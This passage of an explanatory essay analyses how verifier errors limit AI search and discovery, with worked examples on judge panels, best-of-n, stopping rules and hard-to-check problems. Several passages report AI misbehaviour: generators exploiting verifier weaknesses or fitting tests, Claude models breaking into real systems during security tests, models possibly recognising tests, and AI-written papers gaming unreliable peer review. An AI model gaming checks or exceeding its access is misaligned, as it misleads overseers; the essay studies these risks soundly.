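Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they mainly report the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which moves the other way. Both findings can be true if a strong generator's wrong programs pass more often but it writes far fewer of them. Suppose two generators each write 1,000 programs, and the tests accept every correct one. The weak generator writes 100 correct programs, and 5% of its 900 wrong ones pass, so 45 of its 145 accepted programs are wrong, or 31%. The strong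 generator writes 900 correct programs, and 30% of its 100 wrong ones pass, so 30 of its 930 accepted programs are wrong, or 3%.

On an open problem, a strong generator may not have this advantage, because nearly all its candidates are wrong too. The ceiling then depends on the ratio of p to F. If switching generators multiplied F by 20, as it would between the two ends of Iyengar's range, p would also have to rise about twentyfold to keep the ceiling the same. On an open problem, p may well rise by less. The few HumanEval tasks that GPT-4o fails may be the ones with the weakest tests or the most ambiguous instructions.

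False acceptance rates also vary greatly between problems. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs from CodeContests against the public tests, treating the full set of tests as ground truth. The public tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems and many on a few, so an average rate would describe neither group well. A team with a single open problem needs to know the rate for its own test suite, which could be high even if the average on a benchmark of similar problems is low.

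### Majority votes and panels of judges

When no test suite is available, a system can use majority voting as its verifier, drawing many answers to a problem and submitting the most common one. Iyengar applied this to the MATH samples that Brown and colleagues drew from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At least one sample was correct for 98% of the problems, but majority voting levelled off at about 43%. Drawing more samples only identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, so if that answer is wrong, the system becomes more likely to submit it.

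A panel of judges has a similar weakness because the judges' checks aren't independent. If they were, requiring three verifiers with T = 95% and F = 2% to accept a candidate would multiply its odds of being correct by 47.5 three times. On the problem where one candidate in 10,000 is correct, the ceiling would rise from 0.5% to about 91%, and the panel would still accept 86% of correct candidates.

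Real judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language models on answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. On average, a judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, so if the judges had erred independently, six or more would have accepted only about 15% of them.

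Asking more judges can therefore lower precision. Let T_k and F_k be the rates at which a majority of k judges accepts correct and wrong answers. The precision ceiling is

pT_k / (pT_k + (1 − p)F_k),

which depends on the judges only through the ratio F_k/T_k. Going from one judge to k lowers the ceiling exactly when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1,

that is, when voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

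Iyengar gives an example in which 40% of the answers are correct. Every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers and rejects the rest. Of the wrong answers, 60% are plausible, and each judge accepts these with probability 75% and the others with probability 5%. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers. A very large panel deciding by majority vote accepts all the plausible ones, or 60% of wrong answers. It still accepts only 90% of correct answers, so the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

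A higher false acceptance rate doesn't always lower the ceiling. If each judge instead accepts every correct answer with probability 60%, a large panel accepts all of them. This gain outweighs the rise in false acceptances, and the ceiling goes up from 46% to 53%.

Extra judges did negligible damage in the real data. On MATH-500, going from one judge to nine increased the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling and the share of problems solved hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than one, and raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 candidates per question. Only labelled data could have shown that the extra judges would help on GPQA but not on MATH-500.

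Requiring every judge to accept an answer is safer than requiring a majority, because adding a judge can never increase the number of wrong answers they all accept. But the false acceptance rate cannot fall below the share of wrong answers that every judge accepts, and each extra judge may also reject some correct answers.

### Choosing the highest score

When best-of-n picks the highest-scoring candidate, the winner's score usually overstates its quality, because the top score can go to a good candidate or to one that verifier error happened to favor.

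Suppose a verifier's score for each candidate is the candidate's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 candidates scores about 3.5 points above average. Quality and error each contribute half of the variance in scores, so on average only half of that lead, about 1.8 points, comes from higher quality.

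In general, let σ_q and σ_e be the standard deviations of quality and error, and let m_n be the average maximum of n standard normal draws. The winner's average lead is m_n·√(σ_q² + σ_e²) in score and

m_n · σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

in true quality. With equal spreads, this gives the following values.

| Candidates | Lead in score | True lead | True lead with an error-free score |
|---|---|---|---|
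| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Unlike false acceptances, these errors don't impose a ceiling. The true lead is always about 71% of what it would be with an error-free score, and it keeps growing as long as there are better candidates to find. But it takes about 3,000 candidates to reach the lead that an error-free score would give with 100.

This result depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. If large errors are more common than large differences in quality, the highest score in a big batch probably belongs to a candidate with a huge error and about average true quality. A simulation that occasionally fails and returns an absurdly good result would have this effect, and a larger batch is more likely to contain such a failure.

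*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the problem using Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. With normally distributed errors, the law applies only weakly, because the correlation between the score and the true goal falls towards zero very slowly as the score rises. With errors that follow a power law, the correlation can become negative, in which case pushing the score higher makes the result worse.

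Simulations in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) support this. They selected the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 candidates, with quality usually varying twice as much as the error. With normal errors, the winner's true quality kept rising as the number of candidates grew. With heavier-tailed errors, it could rise and then fall back towards the average. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has a tail heavy enough to make its variance infinite, selection never produced a significant gain in quality.

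*Whether or Where?* (2026) tested smaller batches, of up to 512 candidates, in simulations where quality had an upper limit. Quality never declined with normal errors, and it plateaued with Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails. The t-distributions are bell-shaped like the normal distribution, but their tails get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom gets smaller. With six or fewer degrees of freedom, quality declined in every setting, and a closer correlation between score and quality reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. When the size of the errors varied between candidates, best-of-n could do worse than choosing at random.

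Heavy-tailed errors don't always erase the gain, because quality can also be heavy-tailed. If a few candidates are far better than the rest, as may be true of drugs or catalysts, one of them may get the highest score. The result depends on which tail is heavier. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that best-of-n is less exposed to extreme scores than training a model to maximise the score. If the chance of a score above x falls at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some θ > 0, the highest of n scores grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). This bound limits how inflated the score can become, but it doesn't show that quality improves, and it doesn't cover power-law tails, such as those of the t-distributions.

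When candidates are either right or wrong, choosing the highest-scoring one also has a precision ceiling. Iyengar shows that as the number of candidates n grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the highest scores. That share may be higher or lower than the precision of a pass/fail check. Choosing by a score that combined several weaker verifiers gave a correct answer on 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for the model judges. On GPQA, the same method gave a correct answer on only about 43% of problems, less than a single judge.

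One advantage of scores over fixed tests is that a team can adjust the threshold. Iyengar examined 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, 16 of them accepted more of the wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion one. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did, as expected by chance. The stronger model's answers had received higher scores whether they were right or wrong.

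### Wrong results in a growing collection

In a search for many different solutions, the growing share of repeats also lowers the precision of new results, because correct new candidates become rarer while the verifier continues to accept some wrong ones.

Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. Let M be the probability that a proposal is correct and new, and U the probability that it is wrong. The remaining proposals repeat earlier discoveries. As long as new discoveries are rare within each batch,

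wrong results accepted per new discovery ≈ FU/(TM).

Suppose T is 95%, F is only 0.1%, and 80% of proposals are wrong throughout the search.

| Proposals that are correct and new | Share of new results that are wrong | False acceptance rate needed to keep that share at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 1 in 760 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 46% | 1 in 7,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 89% | 1 in 76,000 |

Most new entries in the collection are real discoveries at the start and errors later, even though the verifier hasn't changed. A team that measured precision in the first week would greatly overestimate it for the last. Precision falls more slowly if the generator also learns to make fewer mistakes, since a smaller U offsets a smaller M. An exact verifier prevents this decline, which is one reason searches for formal proofs can run for so long.

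Better checking can keep the share of errors steady as discoveries become rarer, but it takes more computing. Avestimehr and colleagues consider a verifier whose false acceptance rate, F, falls as w^(−b), where w is the computing used for each check. When new discoveries become ten times rarer, F must fall to a tenth, so each check needs 10^(1/b) times as much computing. With b = 1, each discovery takes ten times as many proposals and each check takes ten times as much computing, so the computing used for checking per discovery rises a hundredfold. The formula for F is a simplifying assumption, and some verifiers will still make errors however long they run.

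Retraining the generator on its accepted candidates can compound the verifier's errors. In Avestimehr and colleagues' model of retraining without a fixed reference, each round multiplies the probability of an accepted candidate, relative to one not yet found, by a constant factor e^η. If η is 0.5, ten rounds multiply the probability of a wrong candidate accepted early, relative to a correct one not yet found, by about 150. If retraining also favours candidates similar to the accepted ones, accepting one wrong candidate can make similar wrong candidates more common. Pulling the generator back towards its starting distribution limits this effect but doesn't remove wrong candidates that have already been accepted.

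These results come from a simplified model, and the size of the effect in real systems is unknown. A team can reduce the risk by rechecking accepted results with a more reliable verifier before training on them. This takes much less work than rechecking every proposal, as long as the first verifier rejects most of the wrong ones.

### Stopping rules that limit false discoveries

If the verifier's reliability is known, a system can submit nothing when the evidence is weak. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) gives a procedure for deciding when to accept a proposal and stop. Unlike the success formula, the procedure accounts for the possibility that the generator learns from the verifier's earlier scores and exploits the verifier's weaknesses.

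The procedure needs a record of past runs in which a slow, trusted check has labelled every proposal correct or wrong. In each round of a new run, it compares the verifier's recent scores with those for wrong proposals at the same stage of past runs. The result is an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the proposal is wrong. A wrong proposal therefore has at most a 1 in 300 chance of getting an e-value of 300 or more.

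Suppose a run has 30 rounds and the user will tolerate a 10% chance that the first accepted proposal is wrong. Divided equally, that allows each round a 1-in-300 chance of error, so the procedure accepts a first proposal only if its e-value is at least 300. The e-value cannot exceed one more than the number of labelled wrong proposals, so the user needs at least 299 labelled wrong proposals for each round. Hegazy and colleagues therefore use a second set of labelled runs to work out how far they can lower the thresholds without exceeding the tolerated error.

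In a simulated search where the verifier's highest scores gradually moved away from the correct region, the average share of false discoveries was 8.2%, with the method's tolerance set at 10%. In a second test, on protein design, a fast structure-prediction model, ESMFold, guided the search and a slower one, AlphaFold 3, supplied the labels. Each of two generators had 300 labelled runs of 30 rounds. Raising the tolerance produced more designs and more false discoveries, as intended. This test counted a design as correct if it satisfied AlphaFold 3, which is itself a fallible verifier, without requiring that anyone had made the protein.

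The guarantee limits only the share of false discoveries averaged over all runs, and a run that returns nothing counts as having none. Suppose 90 of 100 runs return nothing and each of the other ten returns one wrong design. The average share is 10%, so the system meets a 10% limit even though every design it returned is wrong. This could easily happen on very hard problems, where correct proposals hardly ever appear. The procedure controls how often a run misleads its user, but it doesn't raise the precision ceiling, which still depends on p, T and F.

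The method also assumes that the new run is statistically like the past ones. This is plausible for a laboratory that designs hundreds of similar proteins. For an open mathematical problem, the past runs would have to use substitute problems, as in a pilot, and the guarantee might not apply to the new run.

### A preregistered test of stricter verifiers

The success formula implies that a verifier with a lower F and the same T should lead to better discoveries. In *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested a related prediction, that stricter verification would increase a language model's advantage over random proposals. They fixed their hypothesis and analysis in advance, and the prediction failed.

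In the experiment, the system looked for rules for two tasks, scheduling factory orders and deciding how much of a vehicle's computing to send to roadside equipment. The second task used the routes of Beijing taxis. Each task had 100 pairs of sessions. For each pair, a language model made 20 proposals and a random generator made another 20. Three verifiers of increasing strictness then filtered the same proposals. For each verifier, the system chose the accepted rule that did best on training data and scored it once on new data.

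On the scheduling task, the model's average advantage over random proposals was 0.28 points with the two weaker verifiers and 0.38 with the strictest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the vehicle task, the advantage fell significantly, from 0.10 with the two weaker verifiers to 0.06 with the strictest.

The result is little evidence for or against the success formula, because the three verifiers hardly differed. Chen and colleagues first tried them on mostly random rules, plus some built to test particular weaknesses. On the vehicle task, the verifiers rejected 34.8%, 35.5% and 36.1% of these rules. The two weaker verifiers led to the same choice in all 100 scheduling pairs and 99 of the 100 vehicle pairs. On the scheduling task, any infeasible rule already received a score of minus one billion, so the system would not have chosen it even without an additional filter.

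The strictest verifier did sometimes change the choice, but not always for the better. On the vehicle task, it rejected any rule that failed when every vehicle had the worst connection found in the data. In one session, five of the 20 proposals passed the middle verifier, and the best of them scored 0.524 on new data. The strictest verifier rejected that rule, and its replacement scored zero. The stress test lowered T in the formula as well as F, and because each session had only a few acceptable proposals, losing a good one did a lot of harm. When the strictest verifier changed the choice, the new choice was better in one of 23 pairs on the vehicle task and ten of 14 on the scheduling task.

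The generator, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, is another reason for caution. It has half a billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and the best of its 20 proposals lost to the best of 20 random ones in about half the pairs. On the scheduling task, combining both sets of proposals improved the score by 1.52 points, far more than any change of verifier did. This comparison was unplanned, and combining the proposals brought no improvement on the vehicle task. Still, the shortage of good proposals may have mattered more than the verifier's mistakes. A stronger generator, running for thousands of proposals, would test the verifier much harder.

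The experiment is still useful evidence that adding checks does not always improve a discovery system. A later analysis by Chen and colleagues suggests that the stress test's benefit depended on load. When vehicles used only 4% of the roadside equipment's capacity, rules chosen with the strictest verifier did slightly worse than those chosen with the weakest. At 22–23%, the strictest verifier's rules did better, presumably because overloads were then common enough to favor rules that had survived the stress test.

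## How to recognise problems where checking is not easier than solving

People call a problem "hard to verify" when its verifier is slow or unreliable, or when it has no verifier. Each of these conditions limits a search in a different way.

A slow verifier limits the rate of discovery. If a team can run m accurate tests a year and a share p of the tested candidates are correct, it makes mp discoveries a year, however many candidates its generator proposes. An unreliable verifier limits the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and more testing doesn't raise that limit. Without any verifier, nobody can establish whether a candidate is correct, so a pilot can't measure p.

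To find out which condition applies, a researcher can imagine having unlimited resources to test one particular candidate. If some test would settle whether the candidate is good, the verifier is only slow. If even the best test would sometimes give the wrong answer, the verifier is unreliable. If people who had seen every possible test result would still disagree about whether the candidate is good, no verifier exists.

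### Calculations that someone must repeat

Some answers contain no evidence of whether they are right. If the only check anyone can name is to redo the calculation, that suggests the problem has this kind of answer.

Computing the ninth Dedekind number is an example of a problem where checking is not easier than solving. The number counts the rules that turn nine yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output, such that changing an input from no to yes never changes the output from yes to no. Van Hirtum and colleagues used 47,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to find it (*A computation of D(9) using FPGA Supercomputing*, 2023). The result has 42 digits, which on their own do not show that it is correct.

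Two partial checks were available. Other mathematicians had proved that the number leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 210. The result does, but so would about one in 210 wrong numbers. Van Hirtum and colleagues also published the 490 million partial results that add up to the total, so anyone can recompute some of them. But if a hardware fault had corrupted just one, recomputing a million chosen at random would have had only a 0.2% chance of finding it. The best evidence came from another mathematician, Christian Jäkel, who reached the same number at about the same time by a different method, which in effect meant doing the work twice.

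Automated search over answers is useless when the verifier has to compute the answer itself to judge a proposal, because even a perfect guess saves no work. The money is better spent on a faster method or a second independent calculation. This can change if someone discovers a certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer easier to check than to find. For example, nobody knew that every prime number has a short certificate of primality until Vaughan Pratt proved it in 1975.

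### Tests that take years

Physical tests often depend on processes that a faster computer can't speed up, such as a crystal growing or a patient recovering. Researchers can usually say which test would settle the question, what it would cost and how long it would take. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

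The published figures for drug trials are unusually good. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, estimated the averages below, in 2013 dollars.

| Stage | Time | Cost per compound | Share that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I (mainly safety) | 20 months | $25 million | 60% |
| Phase II (first evidence of benefit) | 30 months | $59 million | 36% |
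| Phase III (large trials) | 31 months | $255 million | 62% |
| Regulator's review | 16 months | not included | 90% |

Multiplying the shares gives a 12% chance that a compound entering trials will reach the market. Since 60% of compounds enter Phase II and 21% enter Phase III, the average cost of testing one is

25 + 0.60 × 59 + 0.21 × 255 ≈ $114 million.

A company that spends $1 billion a year on trials can therefore start testing about nine compounds a year and expect about one approved drug a year, with the first arriving after eight years. This estimate leaves out the cost of finding the compounds and of tying up money for so long.

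If a generator gives this company another million promising compounds, it still gets one drug a year. Better compounds would help, but output would rise less than the pass rate. If better selection doubled the share that pass Phase II, from 36% to 71%, the company would get only about 1.4 drugs a year, because twice as many of the compounds it starts would go on to the most expensive stage.

The delay is an even bigger problem for a loop that builds on its earlier results. With unlimited money, a company could test thousands of compounds at once, but it would still complete fewer than four eight-year rounds in 30 years. A loop that used Phase II as its final verifier would run faster, but it would accept many drugs that don't work, since 38% of the compounds that advance from Phase II to Phase III go no further.

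### Claims about every case

Many important claims are that something never happens, for example that a computer network has no exploitable flaw. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but no number of failed attempts to find one proves it. Like coNP questions in complexity theory, these claims can have refutations that are quick to check without having proofs that are. A search for flaws is therefore a reliable test of the network only when it demonstrates one.

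The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided a clear example in December 2026. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose security design had passed a review and whose builders had planted no route for an attacker. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the network and expected it to withstand every model released in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded on all 12 of its attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168.

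Testing the network only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have found no flaws. Twelve failures in a row would have implied that this model succeeds less than about 22% of the time, but would not have shown what a better attacker could do. More search is still worth paying for with a claim of this kind, because each flaw it finds is easy to confirm and can then be fixed. For the same money, a new kind of attacker is likely to reveal more than further attempts by one that keeps failing.

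A search can also miss a counterexample that lies outside the data it covers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three, but it had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incident as serious. The second scan is much stronger evidence than the first, but it still depends on the initial filter flagging the right transcripts and on Claude recognising what they contain.

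The same difficulty arises on a larger scale when a company argues that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that severe and pervasive misalignment (a model having aims its makers did not intend) was "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed in its models. The company gave four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it had trained the current models, and its own tests of their behaviour. It rated each as showing only that such misalignment was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they would not all fail together. The company acknowledged that they could if models recognise tests more often than it believes.

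METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk.

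The second criticism is more serious because a clean result, like a critic's approval of a program, is only as reliable as the search for faults behind it. If a model has a 10% chance of having a serious hidden fault, and the tests would reveal it only half the time, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 5%. Running more tests of the same type doesn't help if they would all miss the fault.

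The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. In May, METR (2026) also found that an earlier Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research and development.

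### Questions that only experts can judge

For some questions, the best available check is an expert's opinion. Experts may judge such questions better than chance without being able to write down a procedure that would lead other people to the same verdict. Having several experts judge the same candidates separately and counting how often they agree gives a simple indication of how good this check is likely to be.

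In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for proposals in AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. The researchers first worked alone for about six minutes per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs for about four minutes per proposal and revised their scores.

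The raw opinions of researchers in different pairs matched about as often as they would by chance. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair agreed 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% after them. Baig and colleagues report that agreement was clearly better than chance only for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion. These made up less than a fifth of the comparisons, and agreement on them was 68%.

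The final benchmark kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers had an estimated accuracy of 77% on these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and all the others were within the range expected from guessing. The 77% figure therefore describes expert accuracy when the difference seems clear. On an average pair of proposals, one expert's verdict may predict another's no better than chance.

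Some of Fable 5's shortfall may be easy to fix. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four right of the 18 whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18, the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs.

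Models released after Fable 5 did no better. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general benchmarks for AI agents. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of the models means little. But the results suggest that this kind of judgement doesn't automatically improve along with other abilities.

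A simple model shows what these accuracies mean for a search. Suppose that one proposal in 100 is outstanding, and that a judge picks a winner by comparing proposals two at a time in a knockout tournament. The table gives the chance that the winner is outstanding if the judge's errors are independent from one comparison to the next.

| Proposals | Judge right 60% of the time | Judge right 77% of the time | Perfect judge |
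|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 16 | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| 1,024 | 6% | 49% | over 99.9% |

The 60% judge needs about 1,000 proposals to do as well as the 77% judge does with 16. In practice, both would probably do worse, because real judges repeat their mistakes. A judge who dislikes unfamiliar ideas will reject an outstanding but unfamiliar proposal in every round. Human judges would also need about 170 hours to read 1,024 proposals at ten minutes each.

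All of these accuracies measure agreement with researchers' opinions, and the researchers may be wrong about which projects would succeed. Checking whether they are right would mean carrying out the projects, and people would still have to judge the results.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked at that later stage. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and additional money for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

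The agents did all the engineering themselves, running hundreds of experiments and fixing faults in rented computers. People had to repair only one bug in the surrounding software. But the graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. The grader called this "proof by example", the mistake of drawing a conclusion about every case from only a few.

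A bigger budget would probably not have made these papers acceptable, because both agents spent less than half of their model budget. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software produced nearly all the same failings. The graders may have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the questions in their own way, but neither score was close to acceptance.

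Each agent could use another copy of the model as a verifier by sending it the paper for review. In fifteen rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it made many complaints that the human graders later made too. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign of a generator–verifier gap in AI research that reinforcement learning might exploit. But they point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the reviewer would accept a good paper. A more lenient AI reviewer, from Stanford, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendation too much weight.

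Human peer review is also an unreliable verifier. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers independently. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A system that can write many papers at low cost can exploit this inconsistency. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting 20 of them gives an 88% chance that at least one gets in.

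### Disagreement about what counts as good

Experts may disagree because some of them have made a mistake, or because they want different things. One way to tell is to have them discuss the problem. If they come to agree on the facts and still prefer different answers, the problem lacks the agreed standard that a verifier needs.

Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of their researchers' discussions and found both kinds of disagreement. In 32% of cases, someone had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work, or both researchers found the text confusing. A further 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Experiments could settle many of these, although those about future AI systems would have to wait. Another 21% arose because the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility, and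 no experiment can determine the right weights. The rest had other causes, including uncertainty about how closely a proposal had to answer its question.

Philosophers often disagree about the standard for judging an answer. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that contains $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. Both sides agree on the arithmetic. Players who take only the closed box nearly always end up richer, yet taking both adds $1,000 to whatever the closed box already holds. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which 39% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one. An evaluator that scored answers would have to assume one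 side's theory of rational choice, so its scores could not help settle the dispute.

Policy questions often combine disputed standards with uncertain facts. Even if everyone accepted METR's assessment of the risk from current AI models, they could still disagree about whether that risk was worth taking.

Search can still find the best answer under each standard and discard any option that is worse than another by every standard in dispute. If two groups disagree about how to weigh a policy's cost against the number of lives it saves, both will reject a policy that costs more and saves fewer lives than another. Generating more candidates gives people more options, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement about how to choose among those that remain.

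### Several kinds of problem in one field

The generator–verifier gap varies within a field such as medicine or mathematics, because researchers ask very different kinds of questions. The table lists five questions about the same new drug.

| Question | Available check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Is the molecule small enough to absorb easily? | A program adds up the weights of its atoms | None, for a fixed weight limit |
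| Will it bind to its target? | A computer simulation | Unreliable |
| Does it help patients? | A series of clinical trials | Slow |
| Is it free of rare, serious side effects? | Trials and later monitoring | Unreliable when it finds nothing |
| Is its benefit worth its price and side effects? | People's judgement | No agreed standard |

Even a large trial provides little evidence about rare harm. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases among a million users.

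The ease of checking varies just as much within mathematics. A proof checker can confirm that a formal proof is correct, but experts must judge whether the theorem was worth proving, and the answer may become clear only much later. Likewise, in the project where agents wrote two papers for Kirgis and colleagues, an agent could tell at once whether its code ran but had no comparable check on whether an experiment was worth running.

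Someone deciding whether to use automated search should therefore classify the step that holds up the work, because speeding up the other steps has limited value. If generating candidates and running quick checks take 40% of a project's time, reducing that time to zero makes the project only about 1.7 times as fast.

### What people use instead of a cheap verifier

People have made progress on all these kinds of problems. They have developed drugs, secured networks and improved their theories of morality, mostly without a quick and reliable check. This is a serious objection to the stall claim, that search yields little without a gap. Such a check can't be necessary for all progress, so people must be using something else.

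One substitute for a direct test is indirect evidence. The direct test of Aristarchus's theory that the Earth moves was to measure the yearly shift of a nearby star, which astronomers first did in 1838. Most astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves long before then. The theory explained the motions of the planets, and in the 1720s James Bradley had discovered a different yearly shift in the stars, caused by the Earth's speed. Both kinds of evidence were easier to get than the direct test, and together they were convincing because they would have been unlikely to agree if the theory were false.

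People also reason about a candidate before testing it. Kulkarni (2026), in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II*, built this habit into an AI system called Algorithmist. Some of its agents write a mathematical argument for why an algorithm should work, and others criticise the argument, before the system writes any code. Kulkarni suggests that such analysis can indicate which directions deserve a full experiment, and that this helps most when experiments are slow or expensive. In the cost-per-success formula, such reasoning raises p, so a search needs fewer tests.

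A third substitute is criticism over many years. Ordinary written proofs are not machine-checked, and reviewers miss errors. Algorithmist found one in a 2020 paper about releasing data without exposing individuals. It built a three-item counterexample showing that one of the paper's algorithms did not provide the claimed privacy. Anyone can check a counterexample that small, but the claim had stood for more than five years. A research community can tolerate a fallible verifier because later work gives it more chances to catch errors, which a discovery loop loses if it treats every accepted result as settled.

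These substitutes refute the stall claim if it means that progress stops when candidates are hard to check, but not the narrower claim that extra candidates then add little. People who work under this constraint usually propose few candidates and spend a long time on each. A drug company that can start work on only nine compounds a year spends heavily on choosing them, and would gain little from a longer list unless it could also choose better from it.

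An automated system could in principle use the same substitutes, and Algorithmist already uses two of them. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also received useful criticism, but they mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better design. A model might learn to respond to criticism and judge proposals better from the outcomes of many past projects. But collecting those outcomes is slow, because each project takes months or years and may yield only one verdict, which other experts might not share.

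## How to make a problem easier to check

How hard a candidate is to check depends partly on what the researcher prepares and what the generator must supply. A team can therefore widen the gap for a given problem, either by doing extra work once before the search or by putting more work into each candidate.

### Tests and answer keys

Wei noted that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work beforehand, as competition organisers do when they write an answer key. In the worked pilot, a test suite cost 5 cents per program to run and rejected 82% of the programs, while an expert charged $10 to read one. If writing the suite costs $5,000, the savings on expert reading cover that after about 600 programs.

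More tests catch more bugs, but only bugs that the tests can trigger. If a bug affects 5% of random inputs, 100 random tests miss it only 0.6% of the time. But tests that used only whole numbers would never have found the earlier bug, which affected only decimals. A loop that learns from its test results can also produce programs that fit those particular tests, so the team should hold back some tests for a final check.

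### Certificates

An answer key requires someone to know the answer already. For an open problem, the team can instead require the generator to supply a certificate with each candidate. Suppose the task is to make x + y as large as possible, subject to 2x + y ≤ 4 and x + 2y ≤ 5. A generator proposes x = 1 and y = 2, which gives 3. To show that nothing better exists, it adds the two limits and divides by three:

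(2x + y + x + 2y)/3 = x + y ≤ (4 + 5)/3 = 3.

Anyone can check that line, although it covers infinitely many alternatives.

Producing a certificate takes the generator extra work. In the earlier example, one candidate in 1,000 is correct, a proposal costs 10 cents and a check costs $1,000. Even if the generator can certify only a fifth of its correct candidates, a certificate that cuts the cost of a check to a tenth of a cent lowers the cost per success from $1 million to about $500.

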